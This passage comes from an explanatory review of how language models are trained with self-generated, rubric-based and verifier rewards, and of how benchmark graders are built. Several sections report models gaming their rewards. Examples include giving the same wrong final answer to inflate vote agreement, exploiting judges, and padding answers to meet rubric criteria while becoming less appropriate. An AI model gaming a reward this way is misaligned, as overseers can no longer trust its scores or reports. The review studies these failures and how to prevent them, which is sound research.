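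That 92% overstates the quality of the signal. If the attempts were scored against the true answer, all eight would earn 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question. Scoring them against the vote gives only the two attempts that answered 7 a positive advantage, so training makes that wrong answer more likely. The gains must therefore come from questions where the vote was right, or from improvements that carry over between questions.

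### Random error and shared bias

More votes help only if the errors are random. The table shows how often a majority vote is right on a question with two possible answers, depending on how often a single attempt is right.

| Attempts | Each attempt right 60% of the time | Each attempt right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In the middle column, the model tends towards the right answer, so occasional errors cancel out. In the last column, the attempts share a bias towards the wrong answer, so extra votes make the wrong result almost certain. Repeated scoring doesn't remove a bias either. If a judge passes 95% of flawed memos and 80% of sound ones, averaging a hundred of its verdicts just measures its preference for flawed memos more precisely.

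Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, put a bound on the random part. If each of m attempts is right with probability p, the chance that the sampled majority differs from the model's true majority is at most:

e^(−2m(p − ½)²)

This shrinks exponentially as m grows. The chance that the model's true majority answer is wrong does not depend on m. In general, nobody can detect this error without outside supervision, because a confident majority for a wrong answer looks just like one for a right answer.

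An outside signal helps most where votes are least reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added a tool-based check to the vote and raised a small model's average on three mathematics benchmarks from 45.9% to 48.8%. On one benchmark, the relative improvement over plain voting was 0.2% on the easiest problems and 4.3% on the hardest.

### How agreement turns into collapse

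*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained on the majority vote among its own answers and the other on the true answers. On two of three training sets, the majority-vote copy's peak performance matched that of the other copy. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, both improved at a similar rate at first, but the majority-vote copy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, while the other kept improving.

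As accuracy fell, the voting reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes the reward, because attempts that always give the same answer always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from step 846 of another run. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water, the model correctly calculated 68.4 g but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula, and both attempts earned full reward.

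Shafayat and colleagues found that stopping training early preserves the gains. But to know when to stop, they recommend using a small set of problems with known answers, which brings back some of the outside information the method was meant to replace.

### Rewarding confidence

A model's confidence can be measured from even a single answer. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Intuitor, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), measures how far these probabilities are from uniform, averages the result over the answer, and uses this *self-certainty* as the only reward. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split would score 0, a 90–10 split about 0.51, and a 99–1 split about 1.61. The idea is that models tend to be less certain on unfamiliar questions, so their more certain answers should be correct more often.

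Other confidence rewards use different formulas, but *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that they all measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* reports that base models, which have had only pre-training, initially improved at reasoning about as much with these rewards as with verifiable ones. Their performance then fell below its starting level. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little.

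*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs of Intuitor on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in which self-certainty rose while accuracy on a mathematics benchmark dropped to zero. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models before and after they collapsed on mathematics, and found that those trained on confidence also got worse at programming and general knowledge, while those trained by voting stayed about the same. The voting models may have held up because they had mainly learned to insert a wrong final answer, as in the sucrose example, and their reasoning was largely intact.

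*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for repeated training with a confidence reward, defined as the log-probability a model assigns to its own response. This reward makes already likely responses more likely, which helps if they are also the good ones, but on open-ended tasks they may not be. In the *SERL* experiments, a confidence reward left Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score almost unchanged, at 52.11%, and *SERL*'s summaries beat those of the confidence-trained model 86% of the time.

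### Why the gains end

The main comparison of these methods is He, Zuo and colleagues' *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with one voting reward and four confidence rewards. With all five rewards, performance rose and then fell. Tuning changed when a run collapsed but rarely prevented the collapse, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

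The rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens made the model too brief, because each extra token makes the product smaller. Rewards based on average uncertainty led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Models trained with voting or self-certainty declined more slowly.

He and colleagues trace all of this to one mechanism, which they call sharpening. If a share p of attempts gives the majority answer, and nothing but the usual penalty for drift holds the policy back, a full training step changes that share to:

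new share = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p)

Here k is above 1 and is larger when the penalty is weaker. With k = 2, an answer that starts with 40% of the attempts rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91%. Real training steps change the share in the same direction, but by less. The formula doesn't include correctness, so the vote strengthens a wrong majority as readily as a right one. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also identifies reinforcing wrong answers as a basic limitation of voting.

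To see the effect on individual questions, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Yet training on a wrong answer to one problem could still improve the answers to others. In another experiment, the researchers selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on the majority answers made the model settle on those wrong answers, but its scores on two separate competition benchmarks went up. This supports the idea that much of the early gain comes from making the model more consistent, which helps on problems where it already tends towards the right answer.

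Runs on small training sets also avoided collapse. Over 600 steps, runs with 128 or fewer problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more began to exploit the reward. The researchers suggest that a model can settle on an answer to each of a few dozen problems without changing its general behaviour. Voting is therefore a reasonable way to adapt a model to a small test, but a poor substitute for a grader in large-scale training.

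A model's own verdicts worked better on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, where checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. He and colleagues had models judge their own solutions during training, and the models kept improving. The judge's accuracy fell around step 200, as the policy found ways to exploit it, but later recovered. One instruction-trained model's score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

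Most professional work is hard to check and has no majority answer to reward, since even two good market reports will not match word for word. Without outside graders, a model trained on such work has to judge quality directly.

### Comparing stories one criterion at a time

The strongest evidence that it can do so is Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues' *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), from the University of Oxford and Microsoft Research. They argue that a model can recognise a good story more easily than it can write one, and that training can turn this difference into better writing. Their measure is the *generation-verification gap*, here the average quality of the answer a model picks from N of its own, minus that of a single answer. For two answers, the gap is the product of two quantities:

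gap = average difference in quality × (chance of picking the better answer − ½)

(The chance gives more weight to pairs with larger differences.) Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, two stories differ by 0.2 on average, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time. The gap is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. The gap is zero if the judge is right half the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the gap is −0.02 and the judge does harm, like the judge with t below f.

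The gap also vanishes if the stories all become equally good or bad, however skilled the judge is, so training needs stories that vary in quality. Motwani and colleagues show that a small, idealised training step raises average quality in proportion to the gap, though they don't claim this is guaranteed in real training.

They first tested whether the gap exists. Two Qwen3 models wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair and picked a winner. As judged by GPT-5.2, the chosen stories were better than single attempts, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger model. Jiang and colleagues had found little sign of such a gap, but the models here were newer and compared two stories at a time.

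For training, the judge was a fixed copy of the original model. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote eight stories for each prompt. The judge compared them in pairs on a single criterion, and a story's reward was the share of the other seven it beat. These rewards always average one half across the group, so the policy cannot raise its overall reward by adding the same trick to every story. But a trick that appears in only some stories can still win comparisons if the judge favors it.

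Training began with one criterion, whether the story addressed the prompt, and added another every 100 steps until there were 13. The newest criterion had half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest. Suppose there are three criteria, and a story beats five of the seven other stories on the newest criterion, three on one earlier criterion and four on the other. Its reward is ½ × 5/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 4/7, or about 0.61.

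The 100-step interval came from runs with a single criterion. The stories kept improving on that criterion for all 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion at that point changes the target before the policy can exploit the old one much further.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method also worked on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, where training added a new criterion every 50 steps. The table compares the method with training on a static rubric, which applies all the criteria from the start. A model also judged the stories on FictionBench, the fiction benchmark in the table.

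| Training reward | FictionBench win rate against original model | HealthBench gain | Gain on consensus subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.26% | 7.53% |
| Static rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Added criteria, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.40% | 23.87% |
| Separate rubric for each question | not reported | 13.52% | 10.52% |
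| Added criteria, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | 14.60% | 25.38% |

In fiction, most of the improvement over the static rubric came from comparing stories in pairs. Gradually adding criteria contributed another four points, but did not help without the comparisons. On HealthBench, gradually adding criteria mattered more. Motwani and colleagues suggest that scoring without a comparison is easier for questions such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects than for whether a plot is clear.

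These results seriously challenge the claim that a model cannot supply its own reward. Improvement lasted for more than 1,000 steps, and human annotators confirmed it. But the annotators compared the trained model only with the original, so the evidence for an advantage over a static rubric comes from model judges, whose results did not always agree. On a second fiction benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the trained model's stories over the original model's in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but gave them a slightly lower average score (40.0 against 40.8). Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so judging them on 13 criteria requires at least 364 comparisons for each prompt.

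### Who wrote the criteria

Motwani and colleagues describe their method as working "without new data, human annotations, or stronger teacher models". That is true of the rewards, since nobody labelled stories during training and the judge was no stronger than the policy. The base model also generated the 200 fiction prompts. But the judge's standard for a good story came from 13 written criteria, such as believable motives, natural dialogue and an ending that feels earned.

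The paper doesn't say who wrote the fiction criteria, but it acknowledges that the method "requires a hand-specified rubric" and leaves the automatic discovery of criteria to future work. The researchers drew the health criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics and from criteria in an earlier paper. Some of the gain on HealthBench may come from this overlap between the training criteria and the rubrics used to score the test. In the benchmark's consensus subset, where the gains were largest, several medical professionals had validated each criterion.

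The order of the criteria mattered less than their content. The researchers arranged the fiction criteria from basic craft to originality, but three random orders did as well or better, with win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. They did not test a judge without criteria. *SERL* comes closer to that test, and its gains suggest that comparisons can help without a detailed rubric, at least for a few dozen steps.

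*Rubric Curriculum RL* greatly reduces the human contribution but does not remove it. One page of general criteria can be used for every story, so a person does not have to grade each answer or write a rubric for each question. A model can sometimes supply the reward from its own judgement if someone has already told it what to look for.

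## How a rubric is turned into a reward

The judge in *Rubric Curriculum RL* compared stories with one another, so each story's reward depended on the rest of its group. Most rubric training scores each response on its own. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the standard method, which they developed at the data company Scale AI and tested on medical and scientific questions. Each prompt has its own rubric, with about 7.5 criteria on average, and each criterion has a weight. The reward is the share of the total weight that a response earns:

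reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights

Gunjal and colleagues label most criteria essential, important or optional, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows how such a rubric applies to two versions of the warehouse memo. Memo A calculates the saving correctly and shows its working, but still recommends the warehouse. Memo B gives the right saving and the right advice but shows no working.

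| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saving leaves out frozen goods | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| The recommendation follows from the figures | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| The memo shows how it reached the saving | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| The memo suggests a date to review the decision | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
| Reward | | 1.7 ÷ 3.0 = 0.57 | 2.0 ÷ 3.0 = 0.67 |

A grader that required all four criteria would give both memos 0, and the policy would learn nothing from a group of such memos. With partial credit, the two memos get different rewards. If two more memos met only the first criterion, the four rewards would be 0.57, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33, and the advantages would be about +0.63, +1.31, −0.97 and −0.97.

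A verifier's reward comes from the same formula, with a single criterion. For 17 × 24, the criterion is that the final answer equals 408, its weight is 1, and the reward is either 1 or 0. The formula doesn't require a language model to give the verdicts, so a program could check some criteria in a rubric while a judge checks the others.

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. This has almost no effect under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the rewards. The division does matter in the simpler version of the algorithm, which only subtracts the average.

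### One verdict per criterion or one score for the list

The judge can apply the rubric in two ways. In *explicit aggregation*, it assesses each criterion separately and the formula combines the verdicts. In *implicit aggregation*, it reads the whole rubric, including each criterion's importance, and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1.

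Policies trained with implicit aggregation performed better overall. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a judge can work out how to balance the criteria for each prompt, whereas fixed weights stay the same regardless of the response. The drawback is that a single rating, such as 6, doesn't show which criteria the response failed.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, gives each criterion a separate verdict by default. When a judge considers several qualities at once, a favorable assessment of one may affect its assessment of another. Separate verdicts also let people see which criteria a judge applies badly. When two judges graded research reports against 931 expert criteria, they agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on 14–15% of those about listing items or depth.

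Judges make errors even on narrow questions. On university chemistry answers, the toolkit's judge matched the human graders' verdict on 78.0% of criteria, or 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. Errors at that rate need not ruin a reward, as long as they don't favour one kind of response. If a judge is right 80% of the time on both met and unmet criteria, a response that deserves a score 0.10 higher than another's will still score higher on average, by (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.10 = 0.06.

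The reward can also use the judge's probability that a criterion holds instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the result is often close to a yes or no anyway.

### Faults and the merits that offset them

Some criteria describe faults, such as inventing a figure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula that adds a fault's weight to the score when a response avoids the fault. Rao and Callison-Burch instead subtract the weight when the fault appears, and divide by the sum of the positive weights alone. Suppose the memo rubric also lists inventing a figure as a fault, with a weight of 1.0. Committing that fault would lower Memo A's reward from 0.68 to 0.43 under the first formula, and from 0.57 to 0.23 under the second.

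Under GRPO, the two formulas usually give the same advantages, because one set of rewards is a scaled and shifted copy of the other. The exception is when a response's faults outweigh its merits, because the second formula raises any negative total to 0. A bad memo and a much worse one can then receive the same reward.

The wording of a fault also has to match the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults as things to avoid and reward responses for avoiding them. But one of their example rubrics gives a weight of −1 to an instruction to avoid a certain mistake about ionic compounds. A program that applied this literally would penalise an answer for following the instruction. When they combined verdicts with a formula, they replaced the rubric's weights with a standard weight for each label.

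A more serious problem is that a response can make up for a grave error with small merits. One of the paper's medical questions gives the blood results of a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky. The table applies the paper's weights for this example to two hypothetical answers, one that recommends the full 780 mEq and one that states only the safer dose.

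| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with formula | Safer dose, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 0 | 0 |
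| Omits the risks of overcorrection | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward | | 7 ÷ 22 = 0.32 | 4 ÷ 22 = 0.18 |

The answer with five times the recommended dose scores higher than the safer one, so training would favour it if both appeared in the same group. The standard label weights would rank the two answers in the same order. A larger weight on the dose criterion would correct the ranking for this pair, but enough easy criteria can outweigh any single important one.

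*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and scored the results on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on criteria written for each individual question, the kind that training optimized for. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that doctors had agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
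|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. Changing the weights or shortening the responses made little difference. Scoring responses against the same list as a whole reversed more than a third of that drop, which supports the earlier finding in favour of implicit aggregation.

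Grouping criteria makes the reward for meeting one depend on whether the others are met. If the memo's two essential criteria earned credit only when both were met, Memo B would still score 0.67, but Memo A would fall from 0.57 to 0.23. Grouping also changes the policy's incentives. Suppose the policy learns to leave frozen goods out of the saving in 10% more of its memos. Under the weighted sum, its average reward rises by 0.033 regardless of the recommendations. With the two criteria grouped, and assuming the policy meets them independently, the average reward rises by 0.06 if the recommendation is right 90% of the time, but only by about 0.007 if it is right 10% of the time.

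The incentive was already visible when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Grouping the criteria removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the key recommendation still barely lowered the score.

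A *failure clause* specifies a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the whole group whatever else the response contains, whereas an ordinary penalty can be outweighed by adding more material. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the score under the weighted sum, but it lowered the score by 5.8 points under the rewritten groups.

None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its original level, and a language model rather than a clinician gave the scores. The result also varies by subject. Changing only the aggregation helped in both dialogue and medicine, but in science it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for rewritten groups. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points even with a plain weighted sum, and the reason is unclear.

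Not every criterion needs to be a strict requirement. Giving partial credit for each group of criteria worked about as well as grading each group pass or fail. When all the criteria were in one pass-or-fail group, every response received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sampled sets of responses, so the policy could learn little from those sets.

### What the criteria give the judge

A rubric helps a judge by splitting one hard judgement into several easier ones and by supplying knowledge that the policy did not have when it wrote its answer. A judge with little medical training may not know whether 780 mEq is a safe dose, but it can check whether an answer recommends about 150 mEq. Gunjal and colleagues instruct the model that writes their rubrics to make every criterion clear to a non-expert.

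Self-grading lacks the second kind of help, which lets a judge with a rubric catch an error that it would have made itself. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues give the judge background material that the policy never sees. They derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B. The trained model earned 71.7% of the available reward on rubrics held out from training and improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to the documents.

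Two comparisons in *Rubrics as Rewards* suggest that, at least in medicine and science, rubrics help more by giving the judge facts than by splitting the judgement into criteria. In the first, the judge scored every response for accuracy, completeness, concision and usefulness. These general criteria split the judgement but contain no facts about the case, and they trained much worse policies than rubrics written for each prompt. In the second, the judge had no rubric but compared each response with a reference answer, which supplies the facts without splitting the judgement. This trained policies almost as good as the best rubrics did. General criteria did better in the fiction experiments described earlier, perhaps because a story has no correct answer that the judge needs to know.

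Gunjal and colleagues found that policies did worse when the rubric kept only the essential criteria, but removing the weights or the criteria describing faults made little difference. These tests used implicit aggregation, in which the weights only guide the judge, so weights may still matter in a fixed sum. The criteria describing faults may have added little because a language model wrote them, and it is hard to predict how another model will fail.

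Another experiment tested the judges without training a policy. It used 3,027 health answers approved by clinicians, along with a worse version of each that a model wrote and people checked. Judges rated every answer from 1 to 10. Across judges from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, having a rubric made them more likely to rate the better answer higher, and the smallest judges improved the most. The benefit was smaller when the model writing the rubric had no reference answer. If the approved answers were also the references, though, the test was biased towards rubrics based on them.

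### Training with and without a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues mainly compare their rubric methods with a judge that sees only the prompt and the response and gives a score from 1 to 10. They report that the best rubric method improved on this by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%.

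The larger gain is on a benchmark that also uses rubrics, so it may partly reflect the policy learning to satisfy lists of criteria. The smaller gain, on the multiple-choice GPQA Diamond, is better evidence that the training also improved the policy's answers in another format.

The difference was greater when the researchers trained on HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others from the same benchmark. The policy trained without a rubric scored 23.9%, while one trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%.

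They also varied the size of the judge. They trained each policy from Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, using one of four judges with or without a rubric.

| Judge | Policy score with rubric | Policy score without rubric | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | +2.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% | +0.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% | +4.7 |

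The smallest judge gained the most, and with a rubric it trained a better policy than either of the larger Qwen judges. An effective small judge is useful because a training run may need hundreds of thousands of verdicts. But the scores don't rise steadily with size, and the 14B judge gained almost nothing. Gunjal and colleagues also conclude that rubrics make results depend less on the judge's size. With rubrics, the range of scores in this table narrows only from 3.4 points to 2.9, which is weak support for that claim.

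Training with expert criteria can be cheap once the criteria exist. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B on 402 prompts with detailed instructions and an average of 7.44 expert-written criteria per prompt. Gemini 3 Flash judged each criterion separately. It gave roughly 95,000 verdicts over 50 training steps, at a cost of about $12.

On the 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, and the average response became a third shorter, so longer answers can't explain the gain. But the researchers tested the policy at ten points during training and reported the best version, using the same 81 prompts to choose it and to measure its improvement. The highest of ten noisy scores is probably partly luck, and they had no separate test set to correct for this. When GPT-5.4 mini graded fresh responses from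 the two models, the gain fell to 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. The run shows the method is easy to carry out, but it's only modest evidence that it works.

### How much the judging method matters

If the rubric stays the same, the result can still depend on how the judge applies it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods of automatic grading with experts' grades:

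- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- **List of items:** the judge decides separately whether the response contains each required item, and a program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model divides a general rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm chooses their weights.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
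- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for instructions that reduce grading errors on artificial examples.

The first two correspond roughly to implicit and explicit aggregation. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error as a percentage of the scoring scale. The researchers used the list of items only where experts had specified what an answer should contain, and criteria decomposition only for more subjective grading.

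| Method | School essays | Responses to harmful requests | Biology answers | Agents ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or close to best in every column. On the essays, it was also more accurate than three administrative assistants, and Dev and colleagues estimate that it cost less than a thousandth as much. Smaller judges sometimes did better when they graded one item at a time. On the biology answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, and two other small models also improved. But all three did worse this way on the DNA-ordering runs.

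These results fit with the training experiments but measure something different. A judge that scored every response 20% too high would have a large error in this comparison, yet it would produce the same advantages under GRPO, because only differences within the group matter. Criteria decomposition did poorly with criteria that a model extracted from a general rubric, but separate criteria written by an expert might do better. Four of the five judges came from OpenAI, and none was a reasoning model, so newer judges may handle long lists of criteria differently.

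The choice of judge model can affect grading more than how the judge is used. In an *Autorubric* test on chatbot conversations, three judge models matched the reference label exactly 60.4%, 51.0% and 19.4% of the time. Changing the number of examples, the order of options or the number of repeated judgements shifted any one model's result by little more than five points.

The choice of judge also affects training. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same medical rubrics with each of five judges. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 after, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. Training with several of the judges also made the model's answers much longer.

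Combining judges helped only when Liu and colleagues took the judges' disagreements into account. Policies trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge scored 0.296 and 0.338, respectively. Averaging the two judges' ratings gave 0.307, which was worse than using DeepSeek alone. When the judges disagreed strongly about a response, the researchers then replaced its reward with the average reward of the other responses in the group, which made its advantage 0. This excluded about 5% of responses and raised the score to 0.347.

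## How people build and check graders

The experiments on judging methods all began with a finished rubric. Writing one takes more work than a list of ten short criteria suggests, and building a verifier that a policy can't easily fool takes a lot of work too. AI companies mostly keep their training graders private, so the best public accounts come from people who build benchmarks. Benchmark graders have the same parts as training graders, so these accounts are a good guide to how graders are built, but not to the quality of the graders companies buy.

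### Tests, application states and reference files

Many coding verifiers reuse tests that programmers wrote for their own projects. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how this was done for SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks. Its makers started with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, and kept those that fixed a well-described problem and included tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix. A task was valid only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards, and no passing test broke. Without the first condition, a policy could earn full reward by changing nothing. This process left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the original pull requests.

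Ordinary office software doesn't come with ready-made tests for grading, so suppliers build a replica of the application, and a program inspects it after the policy finishes. If the task is to change a customer's delivery address, the program can look up that customer's record. It can also compare the rest of the database with an earlier copy, in case the policy changed somebody else's address too. The policy earns the reward for any sequence of clicks that leaves the records correct.

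A replica of a website often costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Another complained that many replicas are too buggy to be useful. A bug can spoil both the model's practice and its reward, because an attempt may fail or succeed for a reason that doesn't exist in the real application.

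Other verifiers compare the policy's output with a reference file. *AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a video-editing benchmark, gives an agent a video with one planted defect, such as a stretch of background noise. On each measurement, the broken video scores 0 and the original scores 1, so a repair that closes 60% of the distance between them scores 0.6. The verifier also deducts a little for changes to the rest of the video, and gives 0 to an agent that returns the broken video unchanged.

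In another of the benchmark's tasks, the agent fills each slot in a storyboard with one of k candidate clips. An agent that guesses will be right 1/k of the time on average, so the score corrects for luck:

score = (share of slots correct − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

With three candidates for each slot, an agent that gets two of four slots right scores 0.25 instead of 0.5. Cao and colleagues also removed the sound from every clip. A video generator had made the wrong candidates and could not reproduce the original audio, so an agent might have found the right clip from the sound alone.

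Before using a verifier, its developers ran it on reference solutions, malformed files and submissions designed to cheat. A correct solution that scores 0 because of a file-reading error does as much damage as a cheating submission that scores 1.

People who know the work often can't program a grader for it. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an expert submits a task from their own work, and an engineer converts it into a form an agent can run and tests it. If the engineer finds a gap in the logic, the task goes back to the expert. A committee of experts then checks whether the results are reproducible and the grading is sound.

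### Writing a rubric

Rubric projects usually start by testing the writers. Contributors to *Xpertbench* (2026) had to pass an exam in their field and complete a trial task, which a senior annotator reviewed. Cao and colleagues screened about 50 video professionals and accepted 20. Good editors don't automatically know how to describe good editing, so as part of their training the 20 practised rewriting broad criteria such as "good pacing" into ones that someone could judge from the brief and the finished video.

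The experts then choose realistic tasks. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), scientists, financiers and consultants wrote tasks that they might give a junior colleague, each calling for a report of several pages. The lawyers and finance professionals who worked on *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) drew on questions from their own clients. A realistic task can still be unusable, so reviewers for *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, checked whether the agent had enough information and whether the prompt gave away the answer. They also looked for valid solutions that the rubric would reject.

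For each task, the expert lists what they would look for when reviewing a colleague's work. The list then becomes criteria that a judge can apply one at a time. Akyürek and colleagues require each criterion to be correct, to test one thing, to contain all the information needed to grade it, and to be clear enough that most readers would reach the same verdict. Criteria must not overlap, and together they should cover everything a perfect response would contain. The table applies these rules to possible first drafts for the warehouse memo.

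| First draft | Problem | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The memo is well argued | Readers will disagree | The recommendation follows from the calculated profit or loss |
| The memo uses the right saving | The judge would have to work out the saving | The memo gives the annual saving as £100,000 |
| The memo gives the annual loss and suggests an alternative | Two criteria in one | One criterion for the £20,000 loss and another for the alternative |
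| The memo does not overstate the saving | Repeats an earlier criterion | Deleted |

The revised rubric is easier to apply, but it leaves out some of what the first draft covered. A memo can make a recommendation that follows from its figures and still be badly argued. Someone has to notice what the revision lost and decide whether to add criteria.

Experts then give each criterion a weight, which in *PRBench* ranges from −10 to +10. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of tax law. Experts first choose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. People can agree more easily that a criterion is essential than that it deserves 9 points.

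Rubrics have no standard length. *PRBench* rubrics have 10 to 30 criteria, and Wang and colleagues asked for around 15 to 60. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot to choose a length for *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Short rubrics missed important content, while long ones spread the score over minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so they chose 30 for every case.

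Even criteria written by experts need a lot of correction. Reviewers for *ProfBench* marked 41.4% of criteria as needing improvement at some stage. The 71 experts who worked on *OfficeTown* made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, about one for every eight criteria. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the final *PRBench* criteria.

Rubric writers also test their rubrics on actual work, because reading a rubric doesn't show how it will score. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, tested its rubrics on 30 tasks, using two to four versions of each that people had completed to different degrees. It checked whether each version's score fell in the expected range and corrected the rubrics that failed. Six people spent about 150 hours on the rubrics, even though language models had drafted them.

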